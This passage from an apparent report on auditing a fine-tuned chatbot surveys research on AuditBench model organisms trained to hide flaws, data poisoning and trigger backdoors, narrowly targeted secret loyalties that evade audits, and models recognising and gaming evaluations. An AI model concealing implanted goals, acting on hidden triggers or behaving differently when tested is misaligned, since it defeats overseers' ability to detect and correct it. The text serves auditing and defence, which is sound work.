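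### AuditBench

A game in which the model has only one flaw can't show which kinds of flaw are easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 model organisms (models with a known flaw) from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, some of the models write code that fakes the expected results when a programming task has tests that no honest solution can pass.

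The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. For the first, they trained a model on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. For the second, they used 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess to their implanted behaviours, using two methods. For both, an automated red team first drew confessions out of each model, and another model rewrote those answers to remove the revealing parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learned to avoid the original confessions. The researchers combined fourteen behaviours, two methods of implanting them (training on conversations or on documents) and the two methods of discouraging confession to produce 56 models.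 They report that before the training against confession, the models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9 percent of test prompts, and those trained on documents to about 51 percent. After KTO, the rates were about 1 and 2 percent.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat normally with the model it was investigating and write system prompts for it, and in most settings it had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and a separate model checked whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 tool settings, or 896 investigations per setting.

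| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Text completion, with help from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with help from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help from a second model | 51.6% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty through its internal activity | 22.3% |

In the assisted versions, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. This help accounted for all of the improvement over chat. Without it, text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than chat, at 34.5 to 35 percent. In two thirds of their runs, agents that had text completion never used it.

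In one example, the model's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. An agent using ordinary chat rarely tried claiming to work at Anthropic. But when assisted user sampling had the model write users' messages, it drew on its training conversations and produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic employees. Agents with this tool identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

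The Petri figure comes from an experiment with the program's first version, not the current one. The experiment used the default seeds, most of which were about opportunities for sabotage, and gave the agent the 50 transcripts that Petri had scored as most alarming or bizarre. The transcripts helped with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the count fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others did, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The next section covers Petri's failure to find narrow loyalties.

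### Why the training method changed the odds

Models trained on documents have thousands of written descriptions of their own behaviour in their training data, and text completion prompts them to produce the same kind of writing. With assistance, this tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on these models after supervised fine-tuning, and in 82.6 percent after KTO. Models trained on conversations have examples of the behaviour in their training data but no descriptions of it, so the auditor has less to draw out. The assisted tools helped only modestly on these models, and KTO removed most of that advantage.

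Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, but in only 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with KTO. On the second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

The insurance developer fine-tunes on conversations with customers, so any harmful examples it added would probably be conversations too. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to this audit, although forty examples might have a much weaker effect than the 3,000 demonstrations in AuditBench.

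### Why access to the model's internals did not win

The white-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On conversation-trained models they made almost no difference, and after KTO they lowered the rate by between three and four points.

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of this to how the agents used the evidence. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the agents. In the model that faked programming results, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The sparse autoencoder did help with a model biased against AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to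 8 out of 16. Assisted prefilling, which does not require access to the model's internals, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

This comparison covers only particular tools used by a particular agent, so it doesn't show that access to the weights is worthless. An auditor with the weights can use every black-box technique, including those that commercial chat services block, and can also train the model further. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned small parts of models on examples of a suspected behaviour, which revealed whether the behaviour was already there even when ordinary tests could not. The auditor needs to know what the behaviour is, but not what triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

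### How these experiments differ from a real audit

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden flaw, and the agent was told to find it, whereas a real auditor has to be able to conclude that there is nothing to find. The agent also had ten guesses, so a successful run may contain nine wrong answers. In a real audit, those would be nine false accusations unless the auditor tested each one. The success rates do not measure how often the agent would have cleared a model with no hidden flaw. The Bayes calculation in the previous section, which used 35.5 and 58 percent as detection rates, was therefore too favourable to the test.

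The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, agents identified the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but found the bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of finding a behaviour, ten runs would all miss it about half the time.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the rate of false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would clear both of them a quarter of the time.

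Other differences could make real flaws harder or easier to find than these results suggest. Flaws introduced by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those that emerge gradually in ordinary training. But auditors can now use much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5. In games about deliberate underperformance, which a later section covers, the UK's AI Security Institute found that specialised prompts failed to distinguish the models that were doing this from those that were not.

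### From an odd behaviour to its cause

If the agreement says that the chatbot will never discourage a valid claim, a few reproducible transcripts of it doing so are enough to refute that. They don't show that the developer departed from the agreed training, because several different training histories could have produced them.

The same transcripts could have several causes. The insurer's archive might contain examples of staff discouraging older customers, in which case a developer that trained only on the agreed 10,000 exchanges would have reproduced the habit. Or the developer might have added a round of reinforcement learning in which the grader favoured short conversations, and the model learned that discouraged customers leave quickly. That round would itself be a departure from the agreed training, but nobody would have intended its effect on older customers. Somebody might also have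 added examples on purpose to reduce the number of claims.

Behaviour can also arise from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by writing that AI should enslave humans or by giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

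An auditor who did not know this model's history would probably look for hostile writing in the training data, which contained none. They might also suspect sabotage, though a developer could produce the same effect by carelessly training on poor code. In a further experiment, the answers in the training data still contained insecure code, but the requests asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. So an auditor who correctly guessed that the data contained insecure code still could not have predicted the model's behaviour without knowing the requests that went with it.

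The model in the auditing game also generalised, exploiting five errors that nobody had trained it to exploit. An investigator who assumed that every odd behaviour had its own examples in the fine-tuning data would have looked for examples of these five and found none.

To argue that a behaviour reveals a departure, the auditor has to show that the agreed training would not have produced it. If the base model is publicly available and the insurer supplies the data, the auditor can fine-tune several copies on the agreed 10,000 examples, each with a different random seed, and test them all. If none of five copies discourages older customers, then by the formula used for clean tests, the agreed training could still produce the habit up to 45 percent of the time. With twenty copies, the limit falls to 14 percent, and the habit in the developer's chatbot begins to look hard to explain without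 some additional cause, though the copies would not identify that cause. If the copies do discourage older customers, the agreed data are enough to explain the habit, and the insurer should start by checking its own letters.

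## Hidden triggers and secret loyalties that testing misses

An auditor can investigate a behaviour only if it appears at least once during testing. Someone who wants to hide a departure from the stated training can train the model to misbehave only rarely, or only for people who know what to type. The auditor's chances of finding the behaviour then depend on how often it appears and whether anyone can guess what triggers it.

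### From constant bias to chosen occasions

A backdoor activates only when a particular trigger is present. A secret loyalty is a deliberately instilled, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in which Kwon and colleagues summarise their 2026 paper, sorts loyalties along two dimensions. One is the range of situations that activate the loyalty, from a single password to any conversation that offers an opportunity. The other is the model's freedom of action, from one fixed output to whatever it judges most useful to the principal.

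Researchers have studied some patterns much more than others. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) judges that standard evaluations reveal a constant political bias fairly easily, but did not test this. AuditBench measured how often an automated auditor finds more specific quirks. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) searched for fixed triggers in six models and summarised earlier work on triggers that must appear together. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a narrow loyalty and audited them. In the table's hypothetical examples, somebody wants the insurer's chatbot to benefit one repair firm.

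| Pattern | Example | Do behavioural tests catch it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | The chatbot always speaks more warmly of the firm | Usually, if the tests cover the subject | The judgement of Banerjee and Aarne, not an experiment |
| Frequent quirk | It recommends the firm for any water damage | Sometimes | AuditBench: success in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat, 58 percent with the best tool |
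| Fixed trigger | It approves any invoice that contains a code phrase | Usually not, unless the trigger is easy to guess or the backdoor misfires | Hasan and Hossain: repeating ordinary prompts worked for 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model |
| Several triggers together | It needs the code phrase, a large claim and a particular month | Usually not | The rarity of the combination; failed defences in work that Hasan and Hossain summarise |
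| Narrow loyalty | It steers customers to the firm if they are undecided and in a hurry | Usually not | Lamerton and Roger: fixed techniques found nothing until the auditor knew the principal |
| Broad loyalty | It looks for any safe opportunity to benefit the firm | Unknown | Whether anyone can build one is an open question |

A broad loyalty comes last because the model could show it as rarely as it liked.

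Requiring several triggers at once makes a backdoor much harder to find. If three unrelated circumstances each occur in one conversation in 100, all three occur together in one conversation in a million. An auditor would need about three million random conversations to be fairly sure of seeing the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that inserts flaws only when the codebase is American and a second sign is present that never occurs in the developer's own tests.

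Hasan and Hossain describe earlier work in which researchers built such a backdoor, with triggers spread over different parts of the prompt. On one dataset, altering about 3 percent of the training data was enough for the backdoor to work every time. It activated by mistake in at most about 2 percent of cases, and two defences that look for suspicious words did not stop it.

### How few examples a backdoor needs

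The best-known experiment on hidden triggers in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to be helpful under evaluation but harmful when the context suggested real use, for example when the system prompt gave a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that such a trigger looks entirely harmless, unlike the odd strings of characters used in traditional backdoors.

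The backdoors survived safety training. Lamerton and Roger recount that training the model against bad behaviour that testers had provoked could even hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Subsequent safety training therefore doesn't show that a suspect model is free of backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that later methods have done better at removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, at least in the models that researchers tried.

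In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data an attacker would have to control to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents altered to teach the backdoor into the training data. One hundred of these documents did not produce the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents supplied about one training token in 620,000.

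The same rule held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the models still refused almost all harmful requests, even those that ended in a similar phrase. An auditor who tries a phrase close to the trigger may therefore see no sign that the trigger exists.

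In the insurance case, the auditor should not be reassured that the forty harmful examples make up only 0.4 percent of the data, because the number of examples matters far more than their share. Forty may be plenty for a simple backdoor. The examples a client plants to check for training are a harmless kind of backdoor, and in one experiment five were enough to create one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work in which 32 examples put a backdoor into a safety filter without weakening the filter enough for red-teamers to notice.

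Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic fine-tuning. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. More elaborate behaviour may also need more examples, and Lamerton and Roger have some evidence on this.

*SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to agents, models that operate software tools. In its experiments, an agent leaked login credentials through an extra tool call, but only when the system date fell in 2026. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor. An audit in 2025 that used the real date would have missed the leak, while one that tried a few future years could have exposed it within minutes. With little extra work, auditors can therefore improve their chances of finding a backdoor by varying the date, the language,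 the customer's location and other details that a trigger might use.

A backdoor may also come from outside the developer's company. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety rules. If the insurer's named base model contained such a backdoor, a developer that kept every promise about fine-tuning could still deliver a compromised chatbot.

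### Searching for an unknown trigger

A model with a backdoor may have memorised some of the data used to plant it, so an auditor can try to extract that data. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner collects text from the model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effects on the model's outputs and internal attention. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner is less suited to triggers that depend on context, and because it measures attention, it needs access to more than the model's text.

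*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive message about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have activated the behaviour.

Hasan and Hossain's method, called self-feeding, needs only text. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times, hoping the text will drift towards the fine-tuning data. Hasan and Hossain tried 20 starting prompts on each of six models with between 3 and 15 billion weights. Self-feeding flagged five of the six, although only 19.2 percent of the chains succeeded. It also produced two false alarms on clean models. With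 chains of four steps, it flagged the same five models and produced no false alarms.

The method would probably work less well in a real audit than these results suggest. Poisoned examples made up 80 percent of the fine-tuning data, compared with 0.4 percent in the insurance case. *SilentCall* found that when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the behaviour no longer depends on the trigger, so backdoors trained this way may be unusually easy to set off. The triggers were also plain requests, such as one for login credentials. The harmful answers were explicit labels that a program could recognise, and such a check would miss a chatbot that quietly gave worse advice.

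A scanner called BAIT searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain report that it was tested on 153 models and scored 0.98 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means it perfectly separates poisoned models from clean ones. But BAIT needs token probabilities, and an attacker who knows the method can train the model to evade it.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can often detect when a backdoor activates. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that several methods scored above 0.94 on the same scale for a simple, well-learned trigger. Activation-based methods had more difficulty with a complex contextual trigger. Such detection could protect a chatbot in use, where somebody may eventually send the trigger, but an auditor still needs an input that contains it.

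### A narrow loyalty in three models

If a trigger is a situation rather than a phrase, the auditor has to recreate that situation. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to be secretly loyal to a real politician, whom they do not name. If a user showed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit the politician, the models were supposed to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise they were supposed to behave like normal assistants.

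Lamerton and Roger tested each model on 200 new conversations in which the loyalty should have activated. Another model judged the conversations and reported the loyalty in 70.0 percent of them for the smallest model, 69.5 percent for the middle one and 70.0 percent for the largest. People checked 50 of these judgements and disagreed with five. In all five, the judge had wrongly reported the loyalty, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

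The models behaved normally in at least 97.5 percent of conversations that mentioned the target politician but involved no extreme intentions, and in at least 99 percent of those where a user with extreme intentions supported someone else. On ordinary conversations, their next-token probabilities differed from those of the original models by 0.0019 to 0.0043 nats per token on a standard measure of distance between distributions. For comparison, a coin that lands heads 54 percent of the time differs from a fair coin by about 0.003 nats.

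Small differences per token add up over many answers, so an identity test might still distinguish a model with a secret loyalty from the original. But the test would also detect any agreed fine-tuning.

Loyalty was harder to teach than a fixed response. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model to praise the same politician whenever it saw a fixed phrase. The model learned to do this every time from fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 percent. Early in training, the simple backdoor also misfired on up to 21 percent of other inputs, but this later fell to 1 percent. An attacker who stops training too soon may therefore leave a backdoor that an ordinary test can find.

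### What auditors found at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew. At each level of knowledge, they used five fixed techniques: direct questions, prefilled answers, a prefilled "private" scratchpad, text completion and user sampling. Each technique had ten prompts, and the model answered each prompt three times, giving 150 answers per model at each level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
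|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The circumstances that activate this loyalty, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the circumstances | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The percentages are shares of answers, so an auditor who knew the principal and asked often enough would probably have obtained a revealing answer. Recognising it would have been harder, because models often invent a hidden loyalty when a question suggests they have one. Across the whole experiment, a judge model flagged 106 answers as revealing, but people confirmed only 71 of them.

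To guard against such inventions, the judge was told to count an answer only if it identified the politician, the right circumstances and the right behaviour. A model that only named the politician as its master would have failed, though a real auditor would have followed it up. The zeros therefore don't prove that the answers contained no clues.

Most of the fixed techniques also involve asking the model to describe its loyalty. Lamerton and Roger taught the loyalty through example conversations. This kind of training also made the AuditBench models harder to expose.

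Petri, the automated auditor from the previous section, can act out scenarios instead. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times on each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for the original Qwen models. At level 5, where Petri was told which politician to support and what sort of person to play, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40, 50 and 40 percent of runs, in order of model size.

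The original models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers too. The smallest did so in 70 percent of runs, more often than its loyal counterpart. It had no loyalty, but an extreme scenario was enough to make it encourage harm. An auditor who looked only at those percentages would have identified the wrong model as loyal. The fixed techniques did not have this problem, and none of the three originals produced a confirmed detection at any level.

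Lamerton and Roger also trained three versions of the 7-billion-weight model on mostly ordinary chat, with loyalty conversations making up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the data. Activation stayed between 55.5 and 64.5 percent. In 300 Petri runs across all levels, the loyal behaviour appeared three times, always at level 5.

The researchers acknowledge that 20 or 30 trials per condition leave wide margins of error. They also note that the loyalty activated less reliably with Petri than in their own test conversations, which suggests that training had made it especially narrow. The audits may have failed partly because of this narrowness, but such a loyalty would also fail to activate for many real users. A better-funded attacker might produce one that activates more reliably. The researchers did not try methods that use the model's internals.

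The results also cover only one politician and one family of models. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a later exercise in which Apart Research and Formation Research, Lamerton's organisation, gave participants small models without telling them who the principal was.

### Checking the data for signs of a loyalty

The loyalty was easier to detect from the training data than from the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning each would be as training data, from 1 to 5. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated 5 were poisoned. At 6.25 percent, three of the five rated 5 were poisoned, and at 3.125 percent, one of the three was.

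These figures measure how often an alarm was correct, not how many poisoned conversations the monitor caught. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 or 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations each time.

If the same rates applied to the insurer's 10,000 exchanges, a full scan would flag about 200 harmless ones and perhaps 15 of the forty harmful ones. A person could read all of those in a day or two. A scan of only 100 exchanges would have a 33 percent chance of including a harmful one. The true rates might be better, because insurance letters are calmer than public chat logs, or worse, because harmful advice about a claim is subtler than encouragement to violence.

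A black-box auditor can't do this check without the developer's data. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers can design poisoned data to look innocent.

### The cost of a blind search

An auditor who doesn't know the principal could try every combination of principal and circumstances. Suppose the auditor lists 1,000 possible principals and 100 kinds of circumstances, and runs each combination 20 times, the number Lamerton and Roger give as an example. That makes two million runs. If each took ten minutes and the auditor ran 100 at once, the search would take about 139 days.

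Even then, the search could miss the right combination and flag many wrong ones. Suppose a model without the loyalty gives a loyal-looking answer in 20 percent of runs, and a loyal model does so in 50 percent when given the right combination. If the auditor runs each combination 20 times and flags those with at least 10 such answers, the search has a 59 percent chance of flagging the right one and will also flag about 260 of the other 99,999 by chance.

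Matched controls reduce false leads. The auditor keeps the scenario the same and changes only the principal, so the runs for one politician serve as controls for the others without any extra runs. If the model encourages extreme supporters of every politician, it has weak safety training, and the auditor can drop that scenario. If it encourages the supporters of just one, the auditor has a reason to do more runs with that politician.

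Lamerton and Roger tried this on their 7-billion-weight model at level 5. With the fixed techniques, 18 percent of answers revealed the loyalty when the prompts named the true principal, compared with 4 to 8 percent when they named one of four other politicians. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, so chance could easily explain the gap between 18 and 8 percent. However, the true principal also stood out on three of Petri's four scores. At level 4, where Petri lacked information about the circumstances, the comparison showed no clear difference.

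A threat model, a reasoned list of who might attack and why, reduces the number of combinations. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals for the leading AI companies, mainly senior officials and company executives. Including every insider with access to training would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000. With 25 principals and ten circumstances, the search needs 5,000 runs and takes just over eight hours at the same speed. The insurer's list might be shorter, since few people would profit from influencing its chatbot.

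Careless training could also make a secret loyalty easier to find. Lamerton and Roger trained one model with less attention to selectivity, and it also encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 19 percent of conversations, mostly when those politicians were similar to the principal. An auditor could find a loyalty like that by testing one politician from each group, but the same search would have missed the loyalty in the more selective models.

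A shorter list of possible principals can leave out the real one. If the model is secretly loyal to a supplier that nobody thought of, all 5,000 runs may show no sign of it.

### The case that the threat is addressable

Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that technical researchers should prioritise secret loyalties. They consider the threat serious because models now support military work, run parts of scientific research, write software and help build their successors, so control over a model is becoming more valuable. Researchers have also shown several of the necessary steps separately, including narrow loyalties that evade audits and backdoors that survive safety training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts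 at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to later ones.

They argue that the threat is addressable because a loyalty has to serve somebody. A trigger can be almost anything, but a limited number of people and organisations have the means and motive to corrupt a model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes the same point and adds that each check takes more work. Trying a suspected password takes one query, while testing for loyalty to a government takes many scenarios and a way of distinguishing favouritism from noise. Having fewer candidates to check helps little if the loyalty needs a password to activate it.

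Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this advantage is small for narrow loyalties. Knowing the principal raised the success rate of the fixed techniques from zero to 3–6 percent and did not help Petri. The auditor also needed to know the circumstances, which are much harder to list than principals.

Another possible control is a model from a different company. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one attacker is unlikely to corrupt every leading developer, so a loyalty in one model should show up as a disagreement with the others. Models without secret loyalties also disagree for many reasons, so a disagreement would only be a reason to investigate further.

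In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues go beyond behavioural tests to consider data monitoring, the study of a model's internals and monitoring during use, and they find weaknesses in each. For example, an attacker who can tamper with training might also corrupt the monitor. They call for more test models with known loyalties, trials of existing defences, studies of which attacks are practical, protection of the monitoring systems, and ways to find and remove a loyalty after training.

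The agenda's example from a deployed system is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, it was found to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the agenda, xAI acknowledged the behaviour but described it as an unintended result of information the model had about its origin.

The episode shows that a widely used model can give one person's opinions special weight without users being told, but not that anybody trained it to. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, because the term as used here requires intent. But deliberate training could have produced the same answers, and outsiders would need xAI's records to tell the difference.

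### Doubts about broad loyalties

A model with a broad loyalty would have to understand what its principal wants, notice opportunities, choose a useful action and judge the risk of discovery. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but expected that to change soon. Models have improved considerably since, so their judgement may no longer hold.

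An attacker would also need the model to learn the intended goal and not a similar one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who trains a model to favour Kim Jong Un and ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments in general, which people would soon notice. The post describes this as unlikely to be a serious obstacle and cites Lamerton and Roger's models as evidence that loyalties stay within their intended limits. But their less selective model also favoured similar politicians, and it showed the behaviour in 39 percent of conversations with extreme users who opposed the principal. To avoid such errors, an attacker may need to know in advance where they will occur, which is harder for a goal that applies everywhere.

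Broad loyalties may also require more data. A single comparison suggests this, since a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples and a narrow loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that researchers have already used innocent-looking data to make a model fond of a particular country, but it considers that sentiment far from a strategic plan to serve the country's government.

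Later training might remove a secret loyalty unless the attacker also made the model resist changes to its goals. An auditor would have many more chances to see a broad loyalty than a narrow one, unless the model could tell when it was being tested and waited until afterwards to act on the loyalty.

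## Models that behave differently when tested

A chatbot can pass every test an auditor sets and still behave differently with customers. The best-known cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model may also do well because it trained on similar tests, or because the developer made special arrangements for the audit. All three can produce the same reassuring transcripts, but they have different implications for whether the developer trained the model as agreed.

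### What each cause implies about training

Suppose the insurer's chatbot recognises the auditor's questions as a test, perhaps because they are tidier than real letters, and answers them with extra care. The auditor will then overestimate how well it treats customers. The extra care doesn't reveal anything about which examples the developer trained it on, since models can learn to answer tests more carefully through ordinary training.

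An auditor can look for signs that a model was trained on test questions by comparing its scores on published and new exams. Suppose the named base model scores 72 percent on a published insurance law exam and 70 percent on a new exam of equal difficulty, while the chatbot scores 90 and 74. Fine-tuning on insurance letters might explain the four-point gain on the new exam. The chatbot gained another 14 points only on the published exam, so the developer probably trained it on those questions or close copies. If the agreed data contain no such questions, the chatbot's high score on the published exam is evidence that the developer used other data. If the base model had shown the same gap, the questions would have entered its training data before the fine-tuning began.

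A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and some of its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and software forums. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A high score obtained this way doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the answers.

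A developer determined to pass could send the auditor's queries to a different model, which the identity tests are meant to catch, or add a careful system prompt for the week of the audit. Both would be dishonest, but neither involves training. The developer could also train the model to respond to signs of a test, as in the Chameleon experiment, but that would break a promise to train only on the 10,000 agreed examples.

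### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having a second model read its written reasoning and flag any mention of testing. They can also show the tested model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. With white-box access, they can look for signs of awareness in its internal activity. These methods can give very different figures, because a model may be able to recognise a test when asked without mentioning it unprompted.

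In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, before it acted. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's reasoning sometimes included remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". When the researchers altered this reasoning, they found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common. They therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

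Two of the researchers later looked for the origin of these remarks in o3's training (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's alignment blog). They examined checkpoints from a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had not trained on such tests. An auditor who finds that a model recognises tests therefore can't conclude that the developer trained it on them.

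When asked directly, the model did not become significantly better at distinguishing real transcripts from tests. This suggests that it had only become more inclined to think about tests.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behaviour, metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden checks will run on its code without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use. Metagaming increased on both alignment and ability tests, even where the model's reasoning did not get longer.

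Schoen and Nitishinskaya next compared a late checkpoint from that stage with the o3 that OpenAI deployed after safety training. In a test that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent and metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Even with OpenAI's checkpoints and the model's full reasoning, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In a test of deliberate underperformance, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent and metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 percent.

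### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use. Even so, Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects".

The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. For each transcript from the model's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model with tools for reading internal activity looked for signs that Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent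 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5, all earlier models.

A score of 6 means that the internal evidence connects awareness to a specific choice the model made. The share of tests that Mythos 5.2 recognised could therefore be higher than 43 percent. The figure also does not show whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of either.

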